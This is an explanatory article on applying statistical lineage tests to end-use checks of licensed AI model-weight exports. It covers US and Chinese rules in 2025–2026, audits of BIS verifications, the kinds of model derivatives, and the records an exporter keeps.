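# Lineage testing in end-use checks on licensed exports of AI model weights

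## Licensed exports of model weights: basic terms and the law in December 2026

Lineage testing in end-use checks is a proposed method for enforcing export licences on AI models. A government that licenses the export of a model will want to know, months or years later, whether the foreign recipient kept to the terms. The recipient might have passed the model to someone else, or used it to build a model that the licence forbids. Governments already check exports of machine tools, chemicals and electronics in this way, and researchers have separately devised statistical tests of whether one AI model descends from another. The proposal is to use these tests in end-use checks on exported models. It is based on checks of physical goods and on published experiments, because the United States has no routine licensing of models in force as of December 2026.

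### What leaves the country

The exported item is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. A language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and uses the result to predict the text that should follow. The weights are the numbers by which the program multiplies. Training sets them by making many small adjustments to each one to improve the predictions. The weights determine nearly everything the model can do, and anyone who has them can run, copy and modify the model without the developer's help or knowledge. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) contrasts this with using a model through a company's website or API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends requests to another), where the customer gets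 answers but never receives the weights.

Export controls were developed around physical objects such as machine tools. A machine tool weighs several tonnes and has a serial number, and an inspector who finds it in the factory named in the licence knows that it is not somewhere else. Finding model weights on the licensed server does not rule out copies elsewhere, because copying leaves the original in place and produces an identical file. A copy can also leave the country without customs officers seeing it. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a line that carries ten gigabits a second could send it abroad in under an hour.

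Weights are also easy to change. A few days of fine-tuning, or further training on new material, can alter every number in the file while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. A file-by-file comparison would identify an untouched copy but miss an altered one, so identifying altered copies requires a statistical test.

### The licence, the check and the test

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient. It usually comes with duties, called licence conditions, and breaching one is a violation. The export authority grants licences and checks compliance. In the United States, the export authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce. For model weights, the exporter would be the developer that supplies them, and the holder would be the foreign organisation allowed to keep and use them.

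An end-use check is a government check on who receives an exported item and what they do with it. These checks are established practice for goods. Officials make a pre-licence check before the item ships and a post-shipment verification after delivery, usually by visiting.

A lineage test is a statistical test of whether one model came from another. The tester compares a suspect model with the reference copy, the exact version of the weights that the exporter sent, and looks for resemblances too close to be coincidence. Some tests compare the weights or the models' internal activity; others compare only their answers. The suspect may be a derivative, which is a model made from the licensed weights or from their outputs. Researchers have run lineage tests in experiments, but their use by an export authority is still a proposal.

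### How to read a test result

The result of a lineage test is often a p-value. Suppose an inspector asks a suspect model twenty questions, each with two equally good answers, such as red or blue, and counts how often it chooses the same answer as the reference copy. Assume that an unrelated model would agree half the time. If the suspect agrees on 16 of the 20, the p-value is the probability that an unrelated model would agree on at least 16 by luck, which is about 0.006, or 6 in 1,000. Luck is then a poor explanation but still a possible one.

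The inspector also needs a cut-off, which should be fixed before the test. If 15 or more agreements count as a match, about 2% of unrelated models will be wrongly flagged as derivatives (false positives). If true derivatives, after some retraining, still agree with the reference copy on 80% of such questions, about one in five will fall short of 15 and pass as unrelated (false negatives). Raising the cut-off to 17 lowers the false positive rate to about 0.1% but misses 59% of these derivatives. Asking more questions can reduce both kinds of error.

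All of this depends on the coin-toss assumption. Developers train on much of the same public text, so unrelated models may well give similar answers. If they agree on 60% of the questions instead of half, the cut-off of 15 gives false positives about 13% of the time, and an inspector who still assumes coin tosses will not notice the higher error rate.

The probability that the suspect is unrelated depends partly on how common derivatives are among the models tested, so the p-value is not that probability, though people tend to read it that way. Under the original assumptions, an authority that tested 1,000 models, 10 of them derivatives, would expect to flag 8 of the derivatives and about 20 of the other models, so most of its matches would be wrong.

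### The US entry for model weights, 2025 to 2026

The United States wrote a licence requirement for weights into its regulations in January 2025. In the last days of the Biden administration BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced computing chips and, alongside it, a control on some weights. US export regulations list controlled items under classification numbers, and the new number for weights was 4E091. It applied to closed weights, those that a developer had not published, where training had taken 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. (It also had terms for modified models, which bear on how a licence should define a derivative.)

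Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need nearly four months to reach that threshold. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, traces the threshold to a 2023 US executive order and notes that California's AI safety law, SB 53, also uses it.

BIS never enforced entry 4E091. In May 2025, the bureau under the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The announcement did not rescind the rule, though ChinaTalk treats it as the rescission, and 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS removed the entry through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. That rule (91 FR 74970) took effect on 19 November 2026, with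 comments open until 19 January 2027.

The same rule deleted section 734.9(l), according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This companion provision was a foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that extends US jurisdiction to things made abroad with US technology. With both provisions gone, the regulations no longer single out weights, whether they originate in the United States or elsewhere.

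BIS (2026) announced the November rule as a measure on remote access to advanced chips and did not mention model weights. The rule adds a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight point to a passage in the preamble that also applies the requirement where a data centre's customer is from elsewhere but trains models for a company in one of those countries or provides models to it. A chip exporter may therefore have to ask what happens to models trained on its chips. This duty falls on hardware sellers and does not create a licensed holder of weights for BIS to visit.

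### The Commerce letters of June 2026

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent such an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to a Mayer Brown analysis carried by Mondaq (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Press reports linked the letter to a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and could reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it switched the models off for everyone.

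A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June, eighteen days after the episode began, the administration lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. According to the analysis on Mondaq, Commerce used these powers in two new ways. If the controlled item was the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, Commerce had never controlled that kind of item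 before. The letter also treated use through an API as an export, although three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led industry to believe that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

The June letters are an imperfect precedent for licensing weights. They show that BIS is willing to require a licence for one developer's models overnight, and on grounds other than 4E091, which was still in the regulations at the time. The Mayer Brown lawyers add that BIS could publish a general control later, using a holding category (0Y521) for items that have no permanent entry yet. But the dispute was about who could use the models, whereas the end-use checks discussed here apply to a foreign holder that has its own copy.

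### China's draft catalogue

China has gone further towards licensing weights, though its rules are also unfinished. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the revision by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts 6 of these as prohibitions and 17 as restrictions that would require a licence.

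The draft covers weights. Under Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an exporter would need a licence for the core technologies of a large model, with weights, source code and architecture as the examples, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

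The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) was less clear on how the conditions combine, joining the parameter count to a separate entry on training data as though a model had to meet both. Jincheng Tongda & Neal agree with Akin that meeting any one threshold is enough. They also list key checkpoints, which are versions of the weights that a developer saves partway through training, among the controlled items.

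The conditions cover different numbers of models. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached 10^26 operations, according to ChinaTalk, which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The largest had reached about a fifth of that. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten condition could cover many more, because the draft names no ranking body and allows rankings by criteria as different as safety, training efficiency and volume of use.

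A model can also come under control because of its training data. The draft would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and would require a licence for those trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe a company that trains a model on important data in China and delivers only the weights to a foreign customer. The entry may apply even though the data never leaves China. One of the exceptions covers models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training material, if they meet several further conditions.

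According to the ministry's answers to reporters, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the test for an export is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on infrastructure abroad would be an export, though lower-risk cases, such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud, could receive automatic approval. Offering the model to foreigners through an API, an app or a web page would not be an export. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device, which is a little surprising, since a model that runs on a device has to have its weights there.

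China's proposed AI controls exclude technology already in the public domain, and new open releases could qualify for automatic licences. In practice, the licensing requirement would therefore mostly affect closed models installed abroad, much as 4E091 would have applied only to closed weights.

One part of Announcement 48 is already law. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the listed technologies. The duty also covers exports that were under way on that date, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights to a user abroad as an example of what an exporter must register. A sale of the technology also counts, as does a change of ownership that puts it under foreign control, which can happen without anyone copying a file. ChinaTalk reports that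 the form asks for the recipient, the user and the end use. The law firm warns against mistaking registration for permission. Registration does give the ministry a list of who is to receive which weights, which an export authority would need before it could check anything.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the final scope is to be settled after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still describes the additions as a proposal. Law firms' articles can lag behind events, but both suggest that the ministries had not issued a final catalogue by the start of December. Enforcement is also uncertain. Akin points out that the catalogue rests on China's foreign trade law and its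 technology import and export regulations, which are separate from its regime for dual-use items. Any powers officials have to check on foreign users of dual-use goods would therefore not automatically extend to weights.

It is not known whether any export authority, in the United States, China or elsewhere, has run a lineage test as part of an end-use check. Authorities have had little occasion to do so under export law, because BIS never enforced 4E091, the June letters were in force for less than three weeks and dealt mainly with access, and China's interim system collects registrations before export. An agency could have tried such a test without publishing it, or in a case under another law.

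## How end-use checks on dual-use goods work and what they have found

The United States has inspected exported dual-use goods (goods with both civil and military uses) for decades, and auditors have repeatedly reviewed the records of these end-use checks since the 1990s. Their findings, which are not very encouraging, are the best available guide to how a check on a foreign holder of model weights might go.

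### From selection to follow-up

Export compliance specialists at BIS choose what to check by searching shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which dealt with Russia and Belarus, they do much of this by hand, sifting millions of shipping records with searches and spreadsheets. The specialist proposes a check and, once a supervisor approves it, asks the exporter for records such as the licence with its conditions, the shipping documents and, if possible, pictures of the item.

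The specialist then notifies an export control officer, a BIS employee who works from a US embassy or consulate. The specialist also tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming. The officer arranges the visit with the embassy and the host government. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 of these officers and one analyst in ten locations. Special agents from the United States travelled to countries outside the officers' areas.

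At the site, the officer looks for the item, tries to account for the whole shipment and asks how the company uses it. Officers have little power to press the matter. BIS's special agents can make arrests and execute warrants at home, but they cannot conduct investigations while on a verification trip abroad, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) explained. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings:

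- favourable, if the end user is using the item in full compliance with the licence and US export rules;
- unfavourable, if there are signs of a breach, such as unauthorised use or diversion to another user or place;
- unverified, if the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company would not cooperate, the officer could not find it, or nobody could establish what had become of the item.

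The specialist enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review of firearms exports, defines a "favourable" check as one that finds the inspected party to be a reliable recipient of US goods. That party need not be the end user. For example, an officer who visits a freight forwarder may confirm that it passes shipments on properly without learning where a particular shipment ended up.

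A favourable rating closes the matter. After an unfavourable one, the specialist must add the parties to BIS's internal Watch List, which flags their later licence applications for closer screening. The specialist must also open an investigative lead, which may grow into a criminal or administrative case, and BIS can deny an application or revoke a licence. Parties to an unverified check also go on the Watch List. The specialist may also nominate them for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy US officials could not confirm. Parties on that list face tighter restrictions.

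The State Department runs similar checks on exports of weapons and other munitions under a programme called Blue Lantern, relying mainly on embassy staff.

### Volume, backlogs and missing records

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers carried out about 88% of them. Of the total, 54 were pre-licence checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. BIS processed roughly 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it must have decided nearly all of them without a visit. The number of checks was higher than in fiscal 2022 and 2023, when the case system held 2,988 checks, an average of 1,494 a year.

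China and Hong Kong were the subject of the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June. The auditors took every post-shipment verification that BIS had approved for exports to the two destinations over five fiscal years, 642 in all. They followed each one through the case system to see whether staff had completed it on time and taken the required follow-up steps. They also set the number of checks against the number of exports:

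| Fiscal year (October to September) | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 |

This is about one verification for every 14,600 exports. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, pose little security risk. That objection seems fair, and licences are a better denominator, though the figures are old. GAO counted 428 completed verifications against 7,680 dual-use licences for countries of concern in fiscal 2000 to 2002, or about 6%.

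Ninety-nine of the 642 verifications were still open in the case system, including 23 that BIS had never conducted. Those 23 covered goods worth about $1.75 million, some of them of concern for reasons of national security or weapons of mass destruction. BIS guidance gives specialists ten days to send a favourable result to their supervisor and five days for any other, but half of the remaining 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delay, nobody opened an investigative lead in five cases. In 13 cases, Chinese parties with a bad result were not put on the Watch List, so a later licence application from them would not have triggered extra screening.

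BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system cannot send reminders, and supervisors have to open each record to see its status. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but disputed their finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate. It argued that end-use checks are only one of its tools.

The Russia and Belarus audit, published in May 2026, gives more detail on the ratings. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, officers conducted 676 checks that BIS tied mainly to those two countries. Most presumably took place elsewhere, since BIS was refusing licences for sensitive goods to both and looking for goods that might reach them through third countries. Officers rated 544 checks favourable, 38 (5.6%) unfavourable and 94 unverified, meaning that they could not complete the check. BIS told the auditors that almost 20% had come out other than favourable, which it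 took as proof that the checks worked. Most of that 20% were unverified checks, which can be informative (for example, when a company does not exist at its stated address) but do not establish a violation.

BIS aims its checks at shipments that look risky, so neither percentage estimates how often diversion happens. The eight specialists the auditors interviewed also searched for those shipments in different ways. One searched transactions up to 12 months old, another went back five years, and none carried out a risk assessment. Most did not know about or did not use the document that sets BIS's targeting criteria. A rise in unfavourable ratings could therefore reflect more diversion, better targeting or a change of specialist.

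The auditors then examined 157 of the 676 checks in detail. They included all 132 unfavourable or unverified checks and used their judgement to pick 25 favourable ones. For 111 of the 157, the case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find none, not even the trip report. Supervisors sometimes set the final rating without seeing the photographs, emails or shipping papers behind it.

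Follow-up was also inconsistent. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead. Among the 94 unverified checks, the auditors found 15 parties missing from the Watch List and another 19 that specialists had added only after the auditors asked. The longest Watch List delay was 706 days. In one case, a company did not answer the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. BIS attributed the missed nomination to staff turnover and the Watch List delays to a heavy workload. The same inspector general had reported similar weaknesses in 2020.

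BIS disagreed with two of the auditors' six recommendations. It called a cost study of automated tools redundant because work on such tools was already under way. It also declined to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a numerical target would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets in its annual plan. The auditors have the better case on this point, partly because BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

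The people who make the visits can also have a conflict of interest. In its firearms review, GAO reported that BIS had no dedicated staff for end-use checks in regions where the risk of firearms being diverted was high. BIS could instead ask the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes US exports, to make the visit. An ITA employee might introduce an American manufacturer to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor, in a check that could end the sales. The two agencies had no guidance on keeping these duties separate.

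### Access depends on the host government

A US officer has no general right to enter a company in another country, so a check needs the company's cooperation and usually at least the tolerance of its government. The terms vary by country. When GAO reviewed the checks in 2003, Russia and Hong Kong did not require notice, though some Russian government bodies wanted advance clearance. India had refused access to some sites, but in May 2003 it opened every facility the agents asked to visit. China required the United States to follow a set procedure and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of checks each year.

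China had allowed less before that, under a June 1998 arrangement on high-performance computers. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), a GAO official's testimony to a Senate committee, describes the terms. China treated a US request for a check as non-binding. If it agreed, one of its own ministries would carry out the check, so the Chinese government would be inspecting its own country's companies. US embassy staff could attend only by invitation. China also chose the date and allowed no checks on computers that had been in the country for more than six months.

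The United States and China reached a broader understanding in April 2004 that set procedures for end-use visits to check controlled dual-use goods and created a channel for settling problems. That October, Kenneth Juster, a senior Commerce official, said visits had become more routine, after years in which China had frustrated US teams (*China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004). Juster's department had negotiated the deal, so he was not a neutral judge. When the two governments reviewed it in 2006, they said that its "full implementation" was essential to high-technology trade (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), which suggests that it had not yet been fully implemented.

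On 7 October 2022, BIS announced a stricter policy for checks that host governments prevent. If a government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, whose members need a licence for US items that others can often buy without one. Because these restrictions fall on the company, it has a reason to press its own government for consent.

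The number of verifications for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the announcement, then fell to 174 the next year. The policy probably contributed to the rise, but the figures cannot show how much. China dropped its strictest pandemic controls in December 2022, which made travel easier, and the United States had just imposed broad new controls on advanced chips, which left more to check. The figures also combine mainland China with Hong Kong and count approved checks, including some that never took place.

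### Seeing an item and judging its use

Exporters had shipped high-performance computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. In response, Congress passed a law in November 1997 that required the Commerce Department to check every computer capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations a second that went to any of about 50 countries of concern, with or without a licence.

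Exporters shipped 390 such computers in the first year, and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). In China, it checked one of 191. Of the other 190, 105 had arrived before the June 1998 arrangement, and China refused checks on those as a matter of sovereignty. Another 82 were hard to check because they had shipped without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement called for, which US rules did not yet require exporters to obtain.

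Commerce also warned that the duty would soon be impossible to meet because computers were becoming faster and cheaper. GAO answered that the department had no analysis showing when that would happen.

Inspectors had instructions to record the computer's serial number, see whether anyone had upgraded it, and ask who had remote access to it and why. They were also to look for signs of military ownership and for security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. All 104 completed checks were favourable. In a check that was still unfinished, inspectors found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, so visits can catch a physical diversion.

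The checks were much less effective at establishing how a computer was used. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already concluded that they confirmed a computer's location but not its use. Johnson reported that Energy Department officials considered it easy to conceal what a computer is doing. An inspector could find out by going through the machine's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive and would need expert analysis. Buyers could also add processors to some models without the manufacturer's help or knowledge, so a computer could leave the United States below the licensing threshold and exceed it later. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had done this in breach of the rules, but they provided no evidence of any.

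The 2004 GAO report extended the question to dual-use goods in general. GAO read the reports on 428 post-shipment verifications in eight countries, surveyed the agents who had made such visits, and spoke to 25 of the companies concerned. Almost every licence to a country of concern carried conditions, some of them quite specific. A licence for semiconductor equipment might limit how small the features on the chips could be, and a licence for a chemical might allow its use only in making medicines. Officials often wrote these conditions to make an otherwise worrying export acceptable.

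Agents frequently did not check compliance with licence conditions. They rated 62 of the 428 verifications favourable although no agent had seen the item. They made 104 of the visits to the importer instead of the end user, and rated 57 of those favourable. In January 2003, agents visited a company in Russia that had imported thermal imaging cameras for demonstrations. All but one of the cameras were out in the field, so the agents took the company's word and gave a favourable rating. Nine of the 25 companies told GAO that US officials had not asked about compliance or tried to verify it.

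Only five of the 25 end-user companies had a copy of the licence conditions. When GAO's staff asked one Indian company for the conditions, it showed them its sales contract.

Of the 35 agents surveyed, 26 replied. About two-thirds said it was easy to assess compliance for digital computers, general electrical equipment and machine tools. About three-quarters rated the task as difficult, or midway between easy and difficult, for toxic chemicals, biological pathogens and information systems (a category that included software). Over three-quarters had no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security or several other fields that together accounted for 89% of the verifications.

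In one encouraging exception, Commerce and the Defense Department assembled a team of engineers in February 2003 to check semiconductor manufacturing tools in China. The engineers spent a day learning about the equipment and how to tell whether its user was keeping to the licence, then examined it and concluded that the company had complied. Officials could therefore verify a technical condition when they prepared and sent people who understood the equipment.

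Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations. It changed its trip report to require agents to verify licence conditions, told agents to bring the conditions on visits, and stopped counting a visit as successful unless the agent could check compliance. A new regulation required exporters to give end users the conditions in writing. GAO considered all of these changes complete by 2006. But twenty years later, auditors found that trip reports and evidence were missing, so practice may not always have followed the new rules.

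Unfavourable checks also had limited consequences. Between fiscal 2000 and 2002 Commerce recorded 81 of them worldwide and put 53 companies on the Watch List, but those companies could still obtain licences. One senior official described an unfavourable check as the opinion of two individuals. Commerce officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had started with a post-shipment verification, although their database did not record how investigations had started.

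### What would carry over to model weights

Much of the procedure would need little change for weights. Licences would still name a holder, and the export authority would still need the host government's consent, assign a rating and maintain a watch list. It would probably have far fewer licences to cover, so it might be able to visit every holder. The computer checks of 1998 suggest it should not rely on this, since a legal duty to check everything achieved little where the host government refused entry.

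Specialists now find suspicious transfers by reading shipping records, but a holder can send a file to someone else without creating a customs entry. To find diverted weights, the authority would have to rely on tip-offs, intelligence and models appearing on the market that are suspiciously similar to the licensed one.

Seeing the weights would also prove less than seeing a physical item, because copying leaves the original in place. Under the current definition, an officer could rate the check favourable if the holder's use looked proper, even if a second copy was already running elsewhere.

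A lineage test could help with a narrower question of use, which is whether the holder has built models from the weights that the licence forbids. Testers could compare the holder's other models with the reference copy, which is less intrusive than reading through everything on its computers. A match would be evidence that the holder had made a derivative. The test would not show what the holder asks the licensed model to do, so a ban on military use would be about as hard to verify as it was for computers in 2000. The export control officer could arrange the visit, but the check would need specialists, as the semiconductor check did, to run the test and understand its error rates.

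Customers and affiliates of a licensed holder can play a role similar to that of importers and freight forwarders. A check on the holder might go without a problem while a customer or affiliate in another country has a model derived from the licensed weights. The holder's consent would not give inspectors access to that model, and a different government would control access.

Time matters more with weights than with most goods. A company given notice of a visit has little chance to hide a large machine, but ample time to delete a model or move it to another server. Delays after the visit would also be harmful, because a holder can retrain a derivative in days, and some of the China checks stayed open for years. It would be even worse if the authority lost its records, because nobody could repeat a disputed test without the exact reference copy and the test data.

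For model weights, authorities would probably have to do a larger share of their checks before export. In fiscal 2025, only about 3% of BIS's checks came before shipment. That may be tolerable for equipment that needs spare parts and servicing, which a government can cut off after it discovers a diversion. Weights need neither, and revoking a licence does not disable a copy. An authority that has doubts about a holder would do better to visit before it allows the export.

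## Before export: defining a derivative and recording what was shipped

A lineage test can show that a suspect model descends from the licensed weights, but not whether the holder had permission to make it. Suppose a foreign bank has a licence to retrain a model for its own staff. The retrained model will match the reference copy, and it will still match if the bank sends the same file to a sister company outside the licence. Only the terms of the licence distinguish the two cases, so they have to state which derivatives the holder may make, for what purpose, and who else may have them.

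The exporter also has work to do before it ships anything, because it cannot add a secret mark to a copy that has already left and may be unable to reconstruct training details it did not save. Licence terms and records of this kind are still proposals, but the US rule of 2025 is a precedent for some of the definitions, and researchers have measured how well marks last.

### Copies and derivatives

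There are six main ways to reuse licensed weights, and they differ in what the new model inherits.

| Kind | How the holder makes it | What it inherits | What the licence should settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | Duplicates the file | Every weight | How many copies, and where |
| Compressed copy | Rounds the weights to fewer digits (quantisation) or removes some of them (pruning) | Approximate weights and most of the abilities | Whether it counts as the licensed item |
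| Fine-tune | Trains the model further on new material | The original weights as a starting point | Permitted purposes and amount of training |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone | None of the weights, but it needs them to work | Whether the add-on may go to others |
| Merge | Combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging | A share of each model's weights | Whether any share is small enough to ignore |
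| Distilled model | Trains another model on the original's outputs | Behaviour, and possibly no weights | Whether the holder may train on outputs at all |

Adapters are easy to overlook. The usual type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds two thin grids of numbers beside a large grid of weights. A large grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, a common size, needs 131,072 numbers for that grid, or 0.8% as many. A licence that restricts only copies of the weights would let the holder send the adapter anywhere. An inspector who finds the adapter in use at another company has good reason to ask whether that company also has the weights.

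It would be a mistake to define a derivative by how much its weights differ from the original's. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) used a measure of average distance to compare Meta's LLaMA2 7B with 14 other models of the same design. The three unrelated models were between 115 and 145 away. Seven of the 11 derivatives were less than 10 away, but three were between 82 and 94, and Llemma, a mathematics model, was 189 away. A cut-off high enough to include Llemma would also have included all three unrelated models.

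A definition based on origin avoids this problem. It could cover any model made using the licensed weights or their outputs, directly or through any number of intermediate models. The licence could then permit some of the six kinds and forbid others.

### How the 2025 US rule counted further training

When drafting entry 4E091, which is no longer in the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to decide how much retraining turns a model into a new controlled item. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) measured models by the number of operations (additions and multiplications) used to train them. The count included the main training run and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data. The rule's example gives six operations per weight for each item of training data: two to make a prediction and four to adjust the weights.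 For a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Published weights were exempt, and so were models built on them if the additional training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, whichever was higher. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the percentage in much the same way, as a share of the operations that trained the most advanced published model. The rule's preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5 × 10^25.

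For example, training a published model with 400 billion weights on 35 trillion tokens would have taken 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13), or 8.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. If this is the most advanced published model and its operation count serves as the benchmark, a quarter of the benchmark is 2.1 × 10^25. The fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25 is higher, so it sets the limit.

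Now a company trains the model on another 10 trillion tokens and keeps the result private. This adds 2.4 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.08 × 10^26. The total is over the threshold, but the addition is within the limit, so the new model is exempt. With 11 trillion tokens, the addition would be 2.64 × 10^25, which exceeds the limit, so the company would need a licence to export the model. Under the preamble's figure, the limit would have been 2.1 × 10^25, and both versions would have needed a licence.

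Closed weights had no such allowance. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would stay subject to export controls after any amount of fine-tuning, because further training only adds to the count.

The companion provision for foreign-made weights applied to those produced on certain advanced chips. AGORA's archived copy of the regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes a note extending the provision to foreign models that have been fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise modified after the main training. According to the preamble, the provision would still apply if this later work used different chips, so a foreign developer could not remove a model from US jurisdiction by doing the last stage of training on hardware outside the rule.

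The rule does not mention merges or adapters by name, though its phrase about other techniques probably covers merges. An adapter fits the rule's definition of parameters, which is any value learned during training, but it is unclear whether an adapter in a separate file is assigned the operation count of the model it was made for. A licence should therefore name both merges and adapters.

A separate test covered distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to count the operations spent on generating that data and, if the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations that had trained it. Consider a small model with 30 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, about 1/55 of the threshold. If a closed model with a count of 2 × 10^26 generated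 9% of that data, the small model's count would not change. At 11%, it would rise to more than 2 × 10^26, well above the threshold. A lineage test might reveal the source of the data, but it could hardly distinguish 9% from 11%.

One provision resembled a licence condition on derivatives. The rule let BIS approve some data-centre operators as "validated end users", who could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Outside a list of mostly allied countries, these operators could fine-tune a controlled model without asking BIS only if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 5 × 10^25, enough for very extensive retraining. The operators also had to log the use of fine-tuning tools, keep their compliance records for five years and produce them if BIS asked during an end-use check.

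Operation counts work reasonably well for deciding which models need a licence, because developers know how much training they have done. They work less well for checking a holder, because an inspector cannot determine the number of operations from a model's weights or answers. A licence that caps retraining would also need to require training logs.

### What the exporter should keep

The exporter should store the complete reference copy and the software that runs it, along with a cryptographic hash of every file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code. An officer who gets the same hash from the holder's file can be confident that the file is an exact copy. The hash does not reveal the weights, so the exporter can give it to the export authority before shipment.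 The hash can later settle a dispute about which version was licensed.

Even saving the same weights in another file format changes the file's hash, so the exporter could also hash each layer's numbers in a fixed order and format.

Because no hash can identify an altered copy, the exporter should keep reference responses, which are the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and the probabilities it gave to the possible next words. The record should include the software version, number format and settings, because the same model can answer slightly differently on another chip. The exporter could make the same record for its own compressed versions of the model.

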